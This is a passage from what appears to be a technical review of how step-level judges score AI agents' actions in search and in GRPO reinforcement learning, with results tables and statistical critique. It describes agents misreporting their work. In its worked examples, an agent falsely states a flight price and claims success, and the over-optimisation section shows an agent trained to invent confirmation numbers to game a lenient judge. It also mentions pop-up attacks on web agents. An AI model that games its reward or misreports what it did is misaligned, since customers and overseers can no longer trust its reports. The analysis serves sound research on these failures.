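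| Procedure | What the judge compares | Which actions the agent executes | Reset or copy needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N over attempts | Finished attempts | All actions in all N attempts | Yes, unless the agent only reads |
| Best-of-N over actions | Proposed actions | Only the chosen ones | No |
| Beam search | Next steps of several attempts | Those on every surviving branch, at least | Yes |
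| Tree search | States the agent has reached | Every action it tries | Yes, with returns to earlier states |

A developer can reset a simulated shop to its state before a purchase, but clicking "back" on a real airline's site doesn't cancel a booking. On a real site, the developer could let the agent search freely among read-only steps, but stop it before any step that commits the customer to something. The judge would then have to use $h_t$ alone to decide whether to approve the booking.

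One result from *AgentRM* suggests that judging an action without seeing the environment's reply may lower an agent's score only slightly. Xia and colleagues' judge normally scores an attempt without the reply to the last action, and including that reply raised the agent's average score only from 61.5 to 62.0. But they measured this when choosing between whole attempts, where the judge could already read the replies to all earlier actions, which is easier than deciding whether to approve an irreversible booking.

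### Choosing the best of eight attempts at GAIA questions

Fan and colleagues tested whether step labels help to choose between attempts. Each judge received eight attempts at every question, labelled the steps and gave a final verdict on each attempt. The table compares four ways to choose an attempt. "Verdict" takes the first attempt that the judge considers successful. "Combined" uses the step labels to choose among the attempts with a favourable verdict. The methods in the last two columns use only the step labels, and take the attempt with the highest share of +1 steps or the most +1 steps.

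| Judge | Verdict | Combined | Share of +1 steps | Number of +1 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 35.9 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.7 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 41.5 |

A majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no judge, gets 49.1%. A perfect judge would get 77.4%, because none of the eight answers is correct on the remaining questions. All these percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so one question is worth 1.9 percentage points.

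With DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, the combined method answered 34 of the 53 questions correctly, compared with 30 for the verdict alone and 26 for the majority vote. At least one attempt was correct on 41 of the questions, so the combined method picked a correct attempt about 83% of the time when there was one.

The combined method beat the verdict with every judge, by one to eight questions. That consistency is encouraging, although the judges were all tested on the same small set of questions. The 95% confidence interval around 64.2% runs from about 51% to 76%. Even if the step labels corrected four of DeepSeek's choices and spoiled none, that gain would be compatible with chance (p = 0.125).

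Selecting by final verdict is also a weak baseline, because it takes the first attempt judged acceptable and ignores the rest. A judge that gave each attempt a probability of success could pick the one with the highest, and this might achieve the same gain without step labels. Judges that are more accurate on steps also tend to be more accurate on final verdicts, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 20 judges in AgentProcessBench.

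Step labels alone did worse than the verdict with both versions of DeepSeek and with Gemini. With each of these judges, counting +1 steps got three to five fewer questions right than the verdict, and using the share of +1 steps got one fewer. Step labels did better than the verdict with the two Qwen judges, whose verdicts were poor. For the ordinary Qwen judge, the share of +1 steps also beat the combined method, presumably because the judge's verdicts removed some correct attempts.

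Counting +1 steps favours long attempts. A lenient judge that labels nearly every step +1 will pick the longest attempt, and in AgentProcessBench the failed GAIA attempts are on average almost twice as long as the successful ones. Using the share of +1 steps instead removes that bias, but it can favour an attempt in which the agent takes two sensible steps and gives up.

The labels helped the better judges only when the labels followed the error-propagation rule. Without the rule, the combined method fell to 50.9% with DeepSeek in thinking mode and 52.8% with Gemini, below what the same judges achieved with the verdict alone. This is probably because an attempt that builds competently on one early mistake keeps a high share of +1 steps when the judge rates each step separately. Changing the instructions may also have changed the judges' final verdicts, so the labels might not explain the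 whole effect.

### Why more attempts may not help

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a fraction $r$ of the successes and a fraction $f$ of the failures. If these events are independent, the first attempt that the judge accepts is a real success with probability

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make the judge more likely to accept something, but they don't make the accepted attempt more likely to be right. If $p = 0.3$, $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, the system is right at most 56% of the time, however often the agent tries. Making the judge less lenient, so that $f$ falls to 0.1, raises this limit to 79%.

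Judges that give graded scores can do better than this, because a larger pool may contain an attempt that clearly stands out. But it may also contain a bad attempt that scores very highly. Xia and colleagues tested this on text-based planning games. As the number of candidates grew, the agent kept improving with a judge trained on step values, but eventually got worse with a judge trained only on final results.

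### Earlier results with trained judges

The judge trained on step values has 8 billion parameters and learned from three environments: an online shop, a household game and a science game. Xia and colleagues then used it to guide an untrained LLaMA-3-8B agent on nine tasks, six of which were new to the judge. Most scores are the average share of a task that the agent completed. The overall score is an average weighted by the size of each task's test set.

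| Method | All nine tasks | Planning games | Maze | Tool queries | Tool operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 52.7 | 37.7 | 52.0 | 76.1 | 41.6 |
| Best-of-5, prompted 8B judge | 52.1 | 22.9 | 72.0 | 83.1 | 41.9 |
| Best-of-5, trained judge | 61.5 | 33.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 | 43.9 |
| Beam search, trained judge | 63.3 | 41.4 | 72.0 | 79.3 | 40.6 |

Without training, a judge of this size made the agent slightly worse overall. Beam search with the trained judge scored 1.8 points higher than best-of-5, but it considers 25 actions at each step instead of five. It also did worse than best-of-5 on four of the nine tasks, including both kinds of tool use. The maze scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests the test used 25 mazes, so the drop there would be two mazes.

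The judge also worked with agents it hadn't been trained on. It raised the overall score of the larger LLaMA-3-70B from 62.4 to 74.9. Qwen2.5-14B's overall score rose too, but this hid a drop on tool queries from 80.0 to 48.3. Picking one of the five attempts at random should have given roughly the agent's usual score, so the judge must have given higher scores to Qwen's worse attempts on these queries.

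Choosing single actions can use computation more efficiently. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, had a 7-billion-parameter agent sample two actions at each step and carry out the one with the higher predicted value. The judge's training targets come from trees of earlier attempts:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

The maximum credits a step with the best continuation found, while Choudhury's method takes the average. In the earlier example, three of eight continuations recovered from the overpriced booking, so the average was 0.375. If the best of them succeeded two steps later, the target here would be about 0.81 with $\gamma = 0.9$, before rescaling. Using the maximum makes sense if the judge will also guide the later steps, since the agent is then more likely to find the good continuation. It is risky for actions that charge a card, because the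 charge happens whether or not the agent recovers.

On WebShop, the online shop, the guided agent had an average reward of 70.3, compared with 67.9 for best-of-6. On unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, the household game, it scored 82.8, compared with 69.4. When Lin and colleagues varied the budget, guided search on WebShop scored 70.3 with about 240,000 tokens per task, while best-of-N scored 68.4 with 400,000.

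However, best-of-N in this comparison and the published *QLASS* algorithm both end by picking the attempt with the highest true reward from the environment. The results therefore show that step scores helped the agent produce better attempts, but not that a judge could have identified the best one without access to the true reward.

### Whether benchmark scores predict better search

If a benchmark is useful for choosing a step-level judge, judges that score higher on it should improve search more. Li and colleagues tested this for ToolPRMBench by having several models guide a best-of-8 search on tasks from GTA and BFCL. Judges that were more accurate on the benchmark's pairs from a given source brought larger gains on that source's tasks, and Li and colleagues describe the correlation as strong for both sources. Judges that scored below 50%, meaning they preferred the wrong action in most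 pairs, often made the agent perform worse than it did without a judge.

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both score below 50% on the BFCL pairs, so either these strong models would guide search poorly on BFCL tasks or the correlation has important exceptions. The correlation is evidence against the BFCL labels being mostly noise, since scores on random labels wouldn't predict search gains. But the pairs and the search tasks come from the same sources, so the test can't show whether a score would predict gains on new kinds of task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate search extensively.

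Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) report a higher correlation in *Agent-RewardBench*, whose benchmark tests whether multimodal models can pick the better of two responses. They ran a tree search like Koh and colleagues' on 100 VisualWebArena tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent and five models in turn as the judge. The judges' benchmark scores correlated with the agent's success rates at r = 0.981 (p = 0.003).

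With only five judges, that number is much less precise than it looks. The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation is Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

For r = 0.981 and n = 5, $z$ is 2.32 with a standard error of 0.71, which gives a 95% interval for r of about 0.73 to 1.00, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strong to nearly perfect. The interval also assumes that the five judges are a random sample, but they range from small open models to GPT-4o. Almost any test of general ability would rank such a group in much the same order, so the result doesn't show that this benchmark predicts search better than a general one would. The result is also less useful for choosing between two good judges.

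AgentProcessBench allows a similar check on newer models. Across its five judges, the correlation between step accuracy on GAIA and results for the combined method is about 0.6, with an interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.97, which is compatible with a strong relationship or none. Ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled slightly more GAIA steps correctly than its thinking version (61.8% against 60.2%), yet the thinking version chose a correct attempt on eight more questions. Gemini had much higher step accuracy than both but chose correct attempts less often than DeepSeek's thinking version. Step accuracy counts every label equally, but a choice between attempts depends on the few labels that separate a good attempt from a plausible bad one.

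A judge that improves the success rate can also make an agent less safe. Some of Men and colleagues' pairs come from attacks designed to make a web agent click on a pop-up. GPT-4o had the highest overall benchmark score of the five judges they used for search, but it chose the safe response in only 17.5% of these pairs. An agent whose search is guided by such a judge would be more likely to click on the pop-up than one that chose between the two responses at random. VisualWebArena's success rate wouldn't show this, because it measures only how often the agent completes its tasks.

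## Step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

When a judge guides a search, its scores affect one attempt at a time. In reinforcement learning, they change the policy itself, and so affect everything the agent does afterwards. A formula has to turn the scores into a training signal, and a bad formula can train the agent to fail even if the scores are perfect.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

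The experiments in this section all build on GRPO, the method that also trained the best ToolPRM judge. For each task, the policy makes $G$ attempts, and attempt $i$ receives a total reward $R_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose an agent tries the flight change eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each of its two successes and 0 for each of its six failures. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the agent's words in the successful attempts more likely and its words in the failed attempts less likely.

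Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StraTA*, write the quantity to maximise for a single action $x$ of $|x|$ tokens (words or parts of words) as

$$\mathcal{L}(x, A) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{k=1}^{|x|} \min\left(\rho_k A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right).$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the probability that the updated policy gives to token $k$, divided by its probability under the policy that made the attempt. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good token over 20% more likely does not increase the objective further, which limits how much a single batch of attempts can change the policy.

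In plain GRPO, every step of an attempt shares the advantage $A_i$. In a failed flight change, looking up the booking gets the same −0.58 as buying the overpriced ticket, and GRPO relies on the lookup also appearing in successful attempts to offset this penalty. As in ToolPRM's training, the outcomes provide no training signal if all eight attempts fail. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened on 9 of 16 tasks in the first round of training in ALFWorld, the household text game, and on 14 of 16 in the online shop WebShop.

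A developer can add step scores to the total reward $R_i$. All steps in an attempt still share one advantage, but two failed attempts can earn different rewards. Alternatively, the developer can include the scores in each step's advantage, so that the lookup and the overpriced booking get different values.

### Sum, mean and minimum

To put step scores into the total reward, someone has to combine them into one number. Consider a three-step success and a twelve-step failure, both with correct labels:

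| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in three steps | Three at +1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure in twelve steps | Nine at +1, three at −1 | 6 | 0.5 | −1 |

If these are the only two attempts in the group and the reward is the sum of the step scores, GRPO gives the failed attempt an advantage of +1 and the successful one −1. Summing favours long attempts, as does choosing between attempts by counting their +1 steps.

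The mean ranks the two attempts correctly, but padding can still raise it. If the failing agent adds twelve harmless lookups and the judge scores each +1, its mean rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The mean also makes a serious mistake count for less in a long attempt. An attempt with nineteen scores of +1 and one of −1 has a mean of 0.9, even if the −1 is for charging the wrong card.

*Stop Summation* (2025), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, replaces the sum with the minimum. The value of step $t$ is the lowest score from that step onwards:

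$$V_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \ldots, r_T).$$

Extra good steps can't raise this value. The rule suits a proof, where one wrong line usually spoils the result, but an agent can often recover from a mistake. The airline's agent that entered Sunday's date, noticed the mistake and quoted the right price would have a minimum of −1 over the whole attempt, the same as an agent that never noticed. Every sound step before the mistake would also get −1, so the rule loses much of the detail in the step scores. A false alarm by the judge lowers the value as much as a real mistake does, and more than half of SeekJudge-9B's flags on CUAStepBench are false alarms.

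### When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. The added reward for moving from one state to the next is

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel:

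$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero whenever an attempt has ended, the total added reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. It therefore doesn't change how policies rank, so the best one stays the best. Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

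The progress score of Xi and colleagues has roughly this form, with the agent's chance of success as the potential. If the chance falls from 0.875 to 0.375 and the agent then repairs its mistake, it loses 0.5 and gets 0.5 back. An agent also can't collect rewards by repeatedly reading the fare rules, because the score rewards only a rise in its chance of success. With plain labels, it might get +1 for each reading.

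In GRPO, however, potential-based shaping has no effect if it is added to the total reward, because it shifts the reward of every attempt at a task by the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. It can only help when the scores are applied step by step. The guarantee also covers only the best possible policy, not the policy that a limited amount of training will reach.

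None of the methods below adds rewards in this form, so any of them could in principle make a worse policy look best. Fan, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this about their method and rely on the judge's scores being closely tied to progress on the task.

### SeekJudge's training results

Wan and colleagues put step scores into the total reward. SeekJudge gives attempt $i$ an overall score $S_i^{\text{traj}}$ between 0 and 1 and assigns each of its $N_i$ steps to one of nine classes, each with a fixed score. Completing a part of the task earns +0.15, correcting an error +0.05 and an ordinary useful step 0, while a harmful action or a false claim of success costs 0.15. The reward is

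$$R_i = S_i^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}.$$

Suppose the attempt that booked the 140-dollar flight gets an overall score of 0.20. If its three lookups score 0 and the booking and the false statement score −0.15 each, the mean step score is −0.06. Doubling this mean and adding it to the overall score gives a reward of 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. Step scores can change a reward by at most 0.3 in either direction. Wan and colleagues chose the weight of 2 before training and tried no other.

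The experiments used two policies, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and three parts of the OSWorld desktop benchmark: Chrome, the presentation program Impress and operating-system tasks. Each part had 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks, and each policy trained on one part at a time. A run made 75 updates, each with eight attempts at eight tasks. The comparison runs used OSWorld's own rule-based checks as the reward. Those checks also measured success on the test tasks, averaged over five points during training.

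| Policy | Reward | Chrome | Impress | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Rules | 12.8 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 22.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | SeekJudge | 16.2 | 38.8 | 28.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Rules | 14.5 | 49.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SeekJudge | 20.6 | 50.1 | 24.2 | 31.6 |

(The Impress figures for Qwen3-VL-8B follow from the published averages.) SeekJudge did better in five of the six comparisons, and its average gain across all six was 3.3 points, with a reported standard error of 1.15 points. That error is based on three pairs of repeated runs, which is very little data for estimating noise. Treating the six differences as a sample instead gives a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.8 to 7.3. The result is promising, but it doesn't establish that the judge is a better reward than the rules.

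On the training tasks, however, policies trained with the rules had success rates 7 to 8 points higher than those trained with SeekJudge. With so few training tasks, a policy may learn to satisfy particular checks without learning much that carries over to new tasks. A richer reward might reduce this problem. If so, SeekJudge's advantage on new tasks could shrink with a larger training set.

SeekJudge's reward also depends on the rules, because Wan and colleagues fitted the model that produces $S_i^{\text{traj}}$ to about 1,000 rule-labelled attempts by the untrained policies. When they trained UI-TARS on Impress without this fitting, test success was 36.5%, still 6 points higher than with the rules. The two rival judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, weren't fitted this way and gave only yes/no verdicts. Training with them produced average success rates of 24.8% and 24.1% across both policies,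 compared with 26.5% for the rules, so replacing the rules with a model can make training worse.

### Whether the step scores account for the gain

To see what the step scores contribute, Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS on Impress with four different rewards:

| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| Rules, yes/no | 30.43% |
| SeekJudge, yes/no | 35.94% |
| SeekJudge, overall score | 33.62% |
| SeekJudge, overall score plus mean step score | 38.84% |

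Adding step scores to the overall score raised test success by 5.2 points. But the overall score alone did worse than a plain yes/no verdict from the same judge, so the combined score beat that verdict by only 2.9 points. Repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The 2.9-point gain is about one standard deviation of that difference, which is typical noise, and the 5.2-point gain is less than two. Impress with UI-TARS is also the setting where SeekJudge had its biggest lead over the rules, and the yes/no verdict alone accounts for 5.5 of those 8.4 points.

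Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own reward:

$$R_{i,k} = R_i + 2\,S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}.$$

GRPO then compared each of these rewards with the rewards for every step in all eight attempts. This lowered UI-TARS's average test success by 3.4 points and changed Qwen3-VL's by less than half a point. On the operating-system tasks, UI-TARS's success fell by 10.0 points and Qwen3-VL's rose by 10.3. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that results on only twelve test tasks vary by much more than 2 points.

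The per-step version may have failed to help because the judge's step labels are poor. Averaging over an attempt cancels some of the mistakes, but a per-step reward passes every mistake on to the agent. The step scores are also small compared with the differences between attempts. In the flight example, the booking would get 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22 and each lookup 0.08. If successful attempts earn about 0.9, both values are usually far below the group's average, so training still discourages the lookups.

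### Four other ways to use step scores

**Adaptive-group process rewards.** Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, keep the outcome advantage from the rules and add a second term for each step:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \alpha\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all steps in the group's attempts. A judge built on Qwen3.6-27B first divides an attempt into stretches with one subgoal each, such as "find a Saturday flight". It then gives each action a score from 0 to 1 within its stretch, and each stretch a score from 0 to 1 within the whole attempt. The product of the two is $r_{i,t}$. A useful lookup that scores 0.8 in a stretch that scores 0.8 gets 0.64. The overpriced booking gets 0, even if the agent carried it out smoothly.

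This formula can encourage a good step in a failed attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, each failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.58, so a step in it that scores more than about 1.2 standard deviations above average still gets a positive total advantage. If all eight fail, every above-average step gets a positive advantage. However, a sensible search that finds nothing scores at most 0.4, so training will discourage it where most steps score higher.

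**DRACO.** The judge's step scores are even more important when there are no rules to check success. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, train an agent to use apps without ever telling it whether it completed a task. GPT-5.4 writes criteria for each task after reading the agent's attempts, and drops any criterion that every attempt satisfies. It then marks each attempt on the remaining criteria and names the steps responsible for each verdict. With $p_i$ passes and $f_i$ failures, the reward is

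$$R_i = \frac{p_i - f_i}{p_i + f_i}.$$

GRPO turns this into the usual advantage $A_i$, which DRACO redistributes over the attempt's steps. The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the share of passes among the criteria that name it. A step that no criterion names gets the average quality of the others. The step's weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if $A_i$ is positive or zero and $1 - Q_j$ if it is negative, and its advantage is

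$$a_j = A_i\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all steps.

Suppose the attempt with the overpriced booking has a negative advantage $A$ and five steps of equal length. The judge passes two criteria, naming steps 1 and 3, and fails two, naming the booking at step 4 and the false statement at step 5. The steps then have qualities of 1, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, and get advantages of 0, $A$, 0, $2A$ and $2A$. These add up to $5A$, the same total as in plain GRPO. Most of the penalty falls on the booking and the false statement, and none on the two good lookups. Unlike the adaptive-group formula, this method can never encourage a step in an attempt with a negative advantage.

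**A decision model as judge.** Fan, Zheng and colleagues use Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities, and do no further training on it. They ask it whether each step made progress. The resulting probability $p_{i,k}$ becomes a credit, which they add to the step's advantage with weight $w$:

$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ again cover all steps of all attempts at the task. This worked in ALFWorld but not in WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product in WebShop, so buying scored low and searching scored high, and the agent learned to browse and buy less. The scores may well have been right about each purchase, but comparing them with scores for other kinds of steps discouraged all purchases. Fan, Zheng and colleagues solved this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such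 as one purchase with other purchases. They could spot the problem from the first round of scores, before training had changed the agent.

In **StraTA** (Xue et al.), the agent writes a strategy before it acts. After each attempt, the same model lists the steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task, and each of those steps loses 0.1 from its reward. If success earns 1 and failure 0, a wasted step in a successful attempt still earns 0.9, so the penalty only slightly adjusts the outcome reward. This method needs no separate judge, but a model that doesn't know a better way to do the task may fail to notice which of its steps were wasted.

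### What step scores add in these experiments

Each of these papers reports a large improvement over an untrained agent, but much of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning in general or from other parts of the method. The table therefore compares training with and without step scores, keeping the rest of each method the same as far as possible. All results are success rates in percent.

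| Method | Test | Without step scores | With step scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, in the total reward | OSWorld, Impress | 33.6 | 38.8 | 5.2 |
| Adaptive groups | OSWorld, three applications | 30.4 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| DRACO | AppWorld, standard tasks | 82.1 | 85.3 | 3.2 |
| DRACO | AppWorld, harder tasks | 59.3 | 61.5 | 2.2 |
| Decision model | ALFWorld | 66.3 | 90.0 | 23.7 |
| Decision model | WebShop | 59.1 | 72.2 | 13.1 |
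| StraTA's self-judgment | ALFWorld | 79.0 | 81.9 | 2.9 |
| StraTA's self-judgment | WebShop | 64.0 | 66.7 | 2.7 |

The adaptive-group result is the average of three runs for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc. Shang and colleagues also trained the same agent with SeekJudge's step scores, and it reached 31.4%, only one point above training on outcomes alone. Their "single-run" figures are higher than the averages for every method and application, so they are probably from the best runs. Most of those figures are consistent with a test of 46 Chrome tasks and 47 Impress tasks, the same numbers as in Wan and colleagues' training and test sets combined. The test may therefore include tasks the agent had trained on, and the gain on new tasks could differ.

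On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, an agent trained with DRACO reached a success rate of 85.3%, compared with 69.4% for the untrained Qwen3.6-27B. An agent trained on real outcomes from the benchmark's own unit tests, which DRACO doesn't use, reached 80.0%. But random rewards also raised success, to 74.0%, and DRACO without step credit reached 82.1%. When Gandhi and colleagues used a fixed list of criteria for all tasks, tracing the verdicts to steps added only 0.8 points on the standard tasks and lost 1.1 on the harder ones. They attribute this to general criteria rarely pointing to particular steps. They acknowledge that they didn't measure variation between training runs, and that a better agent isn't proof that the credit went to the right steps.

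The decision model's gains are much larger, and on ALFWorld they appeared in all three training runs. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which initially completed only 7.6% of the tasks. When most groups of attempts contain no success, step scores supply almost all the information about the task, and the agent can gain a lot from them. The question given to the judge also specifies what counts as progress in the game, such as going somewhere new, and what doesn't, such as searching the same place twice without a reason. Part of the gain therefore comes from human knowledge of the game.

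Plain GRPO is a weak baseline for these two environments. GiGPO, which needs no judge, compares the results of attempts that pass through the same state, and it reached 86.3% on ALFWorld and 66.1% on WebShop. Adding the decision model's scores to GiGPO raised these results by 4.9 and 3.5 points. For a developer whose agent often passes through the same states across attempts, these gains are a more useful estimate of what the scores add than the gains over plain GRPO. On a desktop or a live website, two attempts seldom show exactly the same screen, so methods like GiGPO have less to compare and a judge might add more.

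StraTA reached 90.7% on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 75.5% for GRPO. But the ablation in the table, which used a 3-billion-parameter model, suggests that self-judgment accounts for only a small part of such gains. On ALFWorld, self-judgment added about as much as the spread between seeds, which was 2 to 3 points. On WebShop, it added 2.7 points, a clearer gain because the spread was only half a point. When the agent also compared more varied strategies, self-judgment added 8.8 points on WebShop but less than a point on ALFWorld.

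### What judging costs during training

The table converts published prices for judging during training into a rough cost per attempt.

| Judge | What it scores | Attempts | Total cost | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in DRACO | Criteria and the steps responsible | 9,600 | $1,607 | 17 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Whole computer-use attempts | 51,200 | $4,000 | 8 cents |
| DRACO's own policy | Criteria and the steps responsible | 9,600 | $316 | 3 cents |
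| OS-Shepherd, 9 billion parameters | Whole computer-use attempts | 51,200 | $68 | 0.1 cents |
| Decision model | Every step of a text-based attempt | 19,200 | Under $20 | 0.1 cents |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and OS-Shepherd are the estimates by Sun and colleagues mentioned earlier. The table can't show which judge is the best value because the judges do different work. DRACO's judge also writes the criteria, while the decision model reads short text records without screenshots.

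Price matters less in a small run. Judging the 4,800 attempts in each of Wan and colleagues' runs would cost about $375 with Claude Opus 4.8 at these rates and about $6 with OS-Shepherd. But developers repeat runs to compare settings and measure noise. Several of these experiments lacked repeated runs, which would have multiplied the cost.

Gandhi and colleagues cut the cost by 80% by letting the policy judge its own attempts, but success on the standard AppWorld tasks fell from 85.3% to 81.1%. When they rescored the attempts with a simpler version of this judge, it passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed only 1.3% of those GPT-5.4 had passed. To reduce this leniency in training, they had the policy score each attempt three times and counted a criterion as passed only if it passed all three times.

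Judging also takes time, but SeekJudge can process the early steps while the agent is still working, because its descriptions of what changed on the screen and what the agent clicked don't depend on later actions. Only the final search for evidence has to wait for the complete record. This overlap shortened an average round of interaction from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. The time added by judging fell by 66% on Chrome tasks but only 39% on operating-system tasks, where judging had added less time to begin with.

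Shang and colleagues' judge can divide an attempt into subgoals only after the attempt ends, so their system starts the next attempt while the judge scores the finished one. The system collected 92.3 attempts an hour with no judging, 60.3 when it waited for each verdict, and 87.9 when scoring ran in the background.

Scoring all 128 attempts in a round with the decision model took about ten seconds, less than 2% of the training time. The ALFWorld runs still finished sooner than those with plain GRPO, because the agent learned to complete its tasks in fewer steps.

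## How far a benchmark score predicts a judge's value in training

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of attempts, usually by agents that never trained on that judge's scores. In reinforcement learning, the agent changes in response to the scores, so its behaviour moves away from what the benchmark covers and towards whatever the judge overrates. Training also depends on how the scores differ among attempts at the same task, which few benchmarks measure.

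### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of the airline agent's ordinary failures, but 90% of those that end with an invented confirmation number. If 2% of the failures in a benchmark end that way, the judge accepts 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.6% of all failures, which is a good result. But reinforcement learning makes accepted attempts more likely, so the agent learns to invent confirmation numbers more often. Once 60% of its failures end that way, the same judge accepts 58% of all failures, even though the 11.6% was correct for the attempts in the benchmark.

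Choosing between attempts puts less of this pressure on the judge, because the policy stays the same. If all eight attempts in a best-of-8 search fail, there is only a 15% chance that any of them contains an invented number. A training run makes thousands of attempts, and each update starts from a policy shaped by the judge's earlier mistakes.

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the judge's score but makes the real results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a policy against the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Choudhury's experiments showed the same pattern with step scores in a household game, where the agent's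 success rate dropped late in training.

### The spread of scores within a task

Two judges can rank attempts equally well and still differ in how well they train an agent. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the flight change:

| Attempt | Judge D | Judge E |
|---|---|---|
| Books the 60-dollar flight and states the price | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Books the 60-dollar flight without stating the price | 0.70 | 0.51 |
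| Books the 140-dollar flight and admits the overcharge | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Books the 140-dollar flight and says it cost 60 dollars | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Judges D and E both put the attempts in the right order, so their pairwise accuracy is the same. But the standard deviation is 0.316 for D's scores and 0.016 for E's. In basic reinforcement learning, which subtracts the mean from each score but doesn't rescale the difference, E's updates would be about one twentieth the size of D's.

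The general argument follows from the formula for an update. If $\bar r$ is the mean score, $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces attempt $\tau$, then

$$\left\lVert \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\right\rVert = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]\right\rVert \le \sigma_r\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right\rVert^2}.$$

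When a judge's scores barely vary among a policy's answers to the same prompt, the training update is small, however accurate the judge is. Razin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that a reward model's effect in training depends on both its accuracy and this variation.

GRPO removes part of this handicap by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives both judges advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. But the division enlarges random variation along with the useful signal. Suppose each score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.02. Judge D would almost never change its ranking, but Judge E would swap the two best attempts 36% of the time and score the worst attempt above the best one 8% of the time.

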